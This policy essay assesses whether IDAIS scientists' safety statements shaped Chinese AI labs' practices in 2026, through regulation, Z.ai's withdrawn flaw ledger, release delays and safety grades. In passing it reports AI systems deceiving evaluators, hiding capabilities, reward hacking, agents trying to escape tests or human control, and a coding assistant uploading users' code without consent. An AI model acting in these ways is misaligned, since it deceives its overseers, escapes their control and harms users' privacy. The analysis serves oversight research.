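The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 come closer to the signatories' concerns. According to NDTV, developers must get better at discovering, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures require engineering rather than censorship. But a duty to improve sets no obvious threshold for failure. A developer that blocks 60 per cent of its agent's improper actions this year and 65 per cent next year has improved, even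 though about a third still get through.

In September the national cybersecurity standards committee, working under the CAC, published the third edition of the AI safety framework. It warns that models may deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do, according to the news site Arab48. This is close to the Beijing red line against misleading designers or regulators. But the framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Chinese standards also allow, but do not require, developers to commission outside safety assessments.

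A state rule can therefore fail because it covers a different danger from the one the scientists described, because it sets no clear standard, or because the regulator depends on the company for the facts. None of these has been a serious obstacle to regulating content, because an official can type a question into a chatbot and read the answer. It is harder for an official to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

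### The ledger that Z.ai withdrew

State rules can also change what a company tells the public. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model and opened a public ledger of software flaws that its models had helped to find. In it, Z.ai reported 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, of which only 53 were public. It rated 1,097 of the 2,436 as critical or high in severity.

Keeping the other 2,383 private was reasonable, because a description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The totals were still useful to outsiders, because security researchers could have used them to work out how many of Z.ai's claims were sound as projects repaired the flaws and Z.ai published more of them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis on a security company's blog, cites an earlier experiment by other researchers that gave reason to check. AI agents caused 759 crashes in software whose known flaws had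 already been repaired, but only 35 of the crashes still affected the latest versions, and people who examined those 35 confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

Z.ai later removed the ledger. According to Colville, the company now promises on its website to publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. He takes the change as a sign that such channels are subject to government control even when a lab wants to disclose. Chinese rules have restricted the disclosure of software flaws since 2021, including what people can publish before the product's maker has fixed a flaw and whom they can tell abroad.

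Nobody has published an order from a regulator to Z.ai, and the company may have had other motives, such as fear that the ledger would help attackers choose targets. But if that fear were its only motive, Z.ai could have shortened the ledger or taken it down without replacing it. The move to state databases suggests that Z.ai was either following official rules or trying to avoid trouble with officials.

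The change may also have been smaller than it looks. Most of the public flaws listed on the ledger's front page already had a reference number from a Chinese vulnerability database, so Z.ai or its partners were using the state's channel from the start. Outsiders mainly lost the running total, which had let them compare what Z.ai claimed to have found with what it had published.

The IDAIS signatories never asked for a ledger like this, so its removal is not a defeat for them. The removal still matters because a future rule on dangerous capabilities could work the same way. If the law made developers test for deception and send the results only to the CAC, the scientists might have changed lab practice without outsiders being able to confirm it.

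### Professors and signatories inside the companies

A scientist who convinces a company's founder can change what the company does without a rule. This kind of influence depends on personal trust, shared professional standards and people inside the company who can turn a warning into a test. It fails when the same people are also responsible for beating a competitor. Z.ai is the best company in which to look for its effects, because it grew out of Tsinghua and two of its leaders, Zhang Peng and Tang Jie, signed IDAIS statements in 2024.

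In May 2024, two months after Zhang signed the Beijing red lines, Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The timing fits the idea that Zhang's views influenced his company. But the British and South Korean governments organised the commitments, and most of the other companies that signed had no connection with the Beijing meeting.

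In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed domestic commitments organised by an industry alliance that works with the state-linked think tank CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, be more open about their models and test them for weaknesses. Because the alliance is close to a ministry, it can get many signatures quickly, so each signature is weaker evidence of what a company's leaders believe.

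Z.ai provided better evidence in August 2026, when it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, calls Z.ai the first Chinese lab to explicitly delay a release for safety reasons. So the lab with the closest ties to IDAIS was the first to do something that IDAIS signatories had asked for in London that April.

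None of the 25 Chinese signatories of the first four statements worked at Tencent, yet its Hy4 model, released on 4 November, came with some of the most extensive precautions of any Chinese model. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training data to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent later published an 81-page system card, which describes the model and how the company tested it. According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of the most serious risks.

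Comparing two companies cannot settle much, and Tencent's engineers may have had informal contact with the same scientists. Still, if having signatories on staff made a company careful, Tencent should have lagged behind Z.ai. Tencent had other reasons to act, including embarrassment the month before, when agents linked to its cloud business behaved unexpectedly online.

Universities and developers also work together for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk. According to noze's count of contributions to Z.ai's ledger, a laboratory at Tsinghua contributed 325 flaws and one at Nankai University contributed 212, together 22 per cent of the total. These academics clearly had a working relationship with a leading developer, but their task was to find weaknesses in other people's software, and there is no sign that they had a say in when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

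Engineers can also reach the scientists' conclusions on their own. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper about reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its makers intended. The team concluded that this was "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Stuart Russell and other IDAIS signatories have warned for years that an AI system may pursue a badly specified goal in harmful ways. But the Qwen team was writing about how to train coding agents reliably, and it would have run into reward hacking in that work even if no one had warned about it.

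### What customers and investors can demand

In September 2026, customer complaints led Z.ai to change its coding assistant, ZCode, in less than a week. Developers said the assistant had uploaded their code to cloud servers abroad without their consent. Z.ai apologised on Friday the 18th, and by Monday it had disabled some features and published the assistant's code so that developers could inspect it. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported on 24 September that the security overhaul was complete.

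Z.ai also commissioned an assessment from the security company NSFOCUS and a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, which concluded that the uploaded code had been deleted. NSFOCUS was not entirely independent, since it had reported 205 flaws for Z.ai's ledger. But customers got an apology, a redesign and an outside check within days, while the scientists have been asking for independent audits since 2023.

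The customers could see what had gone wrong, knew which company was responsible, and could switch to another product. None of this applies to most of the dangers in the IDAIS statements. A customer cannot tell whether a model hid an ability during testing. If a criminal downloads a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the victims are not the developer's customers, so they cannot punish it by leaving. Customers therefore push companies towards privacy and reliability much more strongly than towards preventing catastrophes.

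Foreign buyers could in principle demand more safety testing. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) gives two examples of American companies that have used Chinese models: Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. In November, the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose such use. Under a rule like that, customers would learn where a model came from but not how safe it was, so a Chinese developer could not avoid the label by testing more carefully. Developers would have a much better reason to pay for safety tests if a market admitted any model with a credible one.

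American concern can still affect a company's reputation. When Concordia AI visited American labs and companies that autumn, researchers wanted to know how seriously Chinese developers took the risks. Chinese developers could answer them directly by publishing test results. But many foreign developers choose Chinese models because the models are cheap and can be downloaded and modified. A lab that closes its models to prevent misuse loses some of its appeal to these developers.

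Investors have less visible influence. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders about existential dangers in its prospectus, according to The Korea Times, and Chinese companies that sell shares may face questions about such dangers too. Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026. Its shareholders would lose money after a serious accident, but also if Z.ai held back a strong model while a rival released one. No Chinese lab is known to have delayed a model at investors' request.

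Commercial interests also help explain why the GLM-5.3 delay was easy to accept. During those two weeks people could not download the model, so anyone who wanted the newest version had to use Z.ai's online service. Z.ai lost some goodwill among people who run models on their own computers, but probably little revenue.

### How much companies publish

The American research firm SemiAnalysis made the broadest count of published safety tests, which China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

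SemiAnalysis's strict standard makes some companies' numbers look worse than their practice. It counted only a measured result or a substantive finding about a specific model, on matters such as harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general promises of safe training, and a result for a company's main model did not count for its smaller versions. A developer that released ten sizes of one model and tested only the largest would therefore score 10 per cent. For this reason SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies.

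Of the 31 models with a result, only nine had one at or before launch. After a later result, a company can still repair a model that people use through its website, but not copies they have already downloaded.

Independent ratings cover more than test results. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July, including three of the four Chinese labs considered here, but not Moonshot AI. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, so it wants developers to be more cautious than most of them are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers assigned the grades. They used 37 indicators, based mostly on public documents, research and press reports, and the institute also sent each company a survey.

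| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic, the top-rated company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall, July 2026** | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
| **Overall, December 2025** | D (1.12) | D- (0.98) | D (1.02) | C+ (2.67) |
| **Risk assessment** | F | F | F | C+ |
| **Current harms** | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| **Safety frameworks** | D- | D- | F | B- |
| **Existential safety** | F | F | F | D+ |
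| **Governance and accountability** | F | D- | F | B |
| **Information sharing** | D | D | D- | B+ |

The three Chinese companies' overall scores all fell between December 2025 and July 2026. In December, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, but Z.ai still failed that category in July. Changes in the indicators or reviewers may explain part of the decline. Alibaba and DeepSeek also did not answer the survey, which probably lost them marks for policies they had not made public.

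The Chinese companies scored best on current harms, the category closest to existing state rules. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- there, ahead of Meta's D-, although Meta beat both overall. One would expect this if Chinese companies mostly do what regulators check. But DeepSeek faces the same rules and got only a D-, so regulation cannot be the whole explanation.

Colville reviewed what Chinese labs disclosed in their technical papers during 2026 and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming about agents that misbehaved in training. Moonshot AI described its trouble controlling its agents but left out some of the behaviour that other labs reported. DeepSeek's openness is compatible with its F grade, because a company can describe a technical problem frankly and still have no published policy on what it would do about a dangerous model.

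### Whether secrecy hides better work

A defender of the companies could argue that these counts and grades measure only what the companies make public. SemiAnalysis accepts that developers may have run tests in private. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document that it evaluates the safety of its models and tries to attack them, but it doesn't link the results to a particular release. Chinese labs have good reasons not to publish their results. Rivals and foreign critics can use a published weakness against them, and after the ledger's removal a cautious lawyer might advise against disclosing anything voluntarily.

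Tencent's system card supports this defence. A company can hardly produce 81 pages of evaluations without people who already know how to run them, so Tencent probably did some of that work out of public view before November. Other labs may have similar teams but no system card.

But secrecy can hide poor work as easily as good work, and it also hides what prompted the work. A lab that tests for deception in private may have listened to a professor, copied an American competitor or found the problem itself. Private tests also fail to meet one of the signatories' main requests, that developers convince other people their models are safe. As a compromise, a trusted evaluator could confirm which tests a company ran and whether it ran them before release, while keeping the scores confidential. CAICT already publishes anonymised results, so it could do this without a new institution.

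### A test of influence

A change in a company's practice is good evidence of the scientists' influence if it passes three tests:

1. It came after the scientists' request.
2. It matches something distinctive in that request, which the company was unlikely to have found elsewhere.
3. Regulation, access to markets or the model's growing capability does not explain it better.

China's registration of AI services fails the first test because the rules took effect in August 2023, two months before the Oxford signatories called for registration of powerful models. Training a chatbot to refuse questions about explosives fails the second test because almost every developer does it. The third test is the hardest to apply because several causes usually act at once.

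The table applies the tests to four requests from the IDAIS statements, using what the companies had made public by early December 2026.

| Request | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot AI | Z.ai | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least a third of AI research budgets for safety** (Oxford, 2023) | No known figure | No known figure | No known figure | Promised billions of dollars in July 2026, with no known share | Distinctive, but no visible effect |
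| **Red lines that no system may cross** (Beijing, 2024) | Commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | Published research on agents that try to leave a test | None known | None known, although two of its leaders signed IDAIS statements | Right order and subject; official guidance and foreign accidents are equally good explanations |
| **Proof of safety before release** (Beijing and Venice, 2024) | V4 Pro was apparently already available | New guardrails, but no known proof to outsiders | No known proof to outsiders | Two weeks of its own tests on GLM-5.3 | Partial, and mostly without outside judges |
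| **Delays, identity checks or other limits on dangerous models** (London, 2026) | None known | Kept its most powerful model closed | Reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights and verified users of its most sensitive functions | Right order, but American companies had similar limits |

None of the changes passes all three tests. The most distinctive request, for a third of research budgets, has had no visible effect on any of the four companies. The requests that companies have partly adopted are ones that leading American labs were already following. Anthropic, for example, restricted its Mythos models to vetted organisations. Chinese engineers watch American releases closely and could have copied these limits without reading an IDAIS statement.

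DeepSeek's assessment is the strongest candidate for a company action that the scientists influenced. Escape from human control has been the signatories' central fear since Oxford, and a company that only wanted to satisfy customers would probably have started with something else. But DeepSeek seems to have commissioned the assessment after the CAC's September framework warned about models that evade control, and may have wanted to show officials that it took the warning seriously. Evidence that DeepSeek had planned the assessment before September, or had used thresholds from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework, would make the scientists' influence much more likely.

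Alibaba's closed model is the weakest evidence that scientists' positions show up in what Chinese companies do. Keeping a model closed prevents people from removing its safeguards, but it also stops competitors from offering the same model more cheaply.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026 without announcing a safety delay, but two months later it delayed its next model, GLM-5.3. The London statement was public before both releases, and Tang Jie and Zhang Peng had signed their statements two years earlier, so these statements alone cannot explain why Z.ai treated the models differently.

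The change was in the model's ability to attack. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 hacking tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. In CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai put it slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at identifying known flaws (84.5 per cent to 83.8) but well behind at turning them into working attacks. Nobody had independently verified these scores. The attack on Hugging Face had also happened between the two releases.

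The comparison cannot rule out the scientists' influence. The London signatories asked for delays only when tests justified them, so a lab that followed their advice would have released GLM-5.2 and delayed GLM-5.3, as Z.ai did. The comparison does show that capability triggered the delay. The scientists may have helped Z.ai decide how to respond, but so may the example of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Z.ai also departed from the American example in a way the signatories would not have liked. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts its temporary safeguards with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models most capable of hacking. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once it had released them. Two weeks of testing protects the public only if the company is willing to withhold the weights when it finds a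 problem.

### Slow diffusion or cheap promises

One reading of this record is that the scientists' ideas are spreading slowly. In 2023 the scientists asked for independent audits and limits on dangerous models, and in late 2026 Chinese companies began to commission outside evaluations and restrict what their models could do. On this reading, a company is unlikely to act at once on a general warning because it needs tests that its engineers can run. Chinese researchers have supplied some, and a company can dispute the results but will find them harder to ignore than a petition. Thorbecke describes a recent study by a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University, which tested five leading open-weight models and found measurable early signs of the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

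The opposing reading is that companies make promises that require little of them and follow the state's lead. The commitments they signed in 2024 set no penalty for violations, and two years later reviewers still gave the companies very low grades. When they did act, it was within a few months of a major accident, a new official framework and the announcement of a law. The measures were also inexpensive, since Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks and Moonshot AI weakened skills that most of its paying customers do not need.

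The second reading explains the period up to July 2026 better. If the scientists' ideas had been spreading through the industry since 2023, the grades or the share of models with published tests should have shown some sign of it. Since August, the companies have done more than sign statements, and Tencent in particular left useful material out of a model's training. But regulation, foreign examples and stronger models can explain most of this. The scientists' most likely contribution is that tests for loss of control were available in China when companies started to want them.

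The two readings predict different behaviour when caution hurts business. If companies are only following the state, they will test only what the new law specifies. If they have accepted the scientists' reasons, at least one should eventually take a safety measure that Chinese officials have not requested and American competitors have not already taken. It might publish the share of its research budget that goes to safety, or withhold a model's weights because the model deceived its testers, even if a rival was about to release a comparable model.
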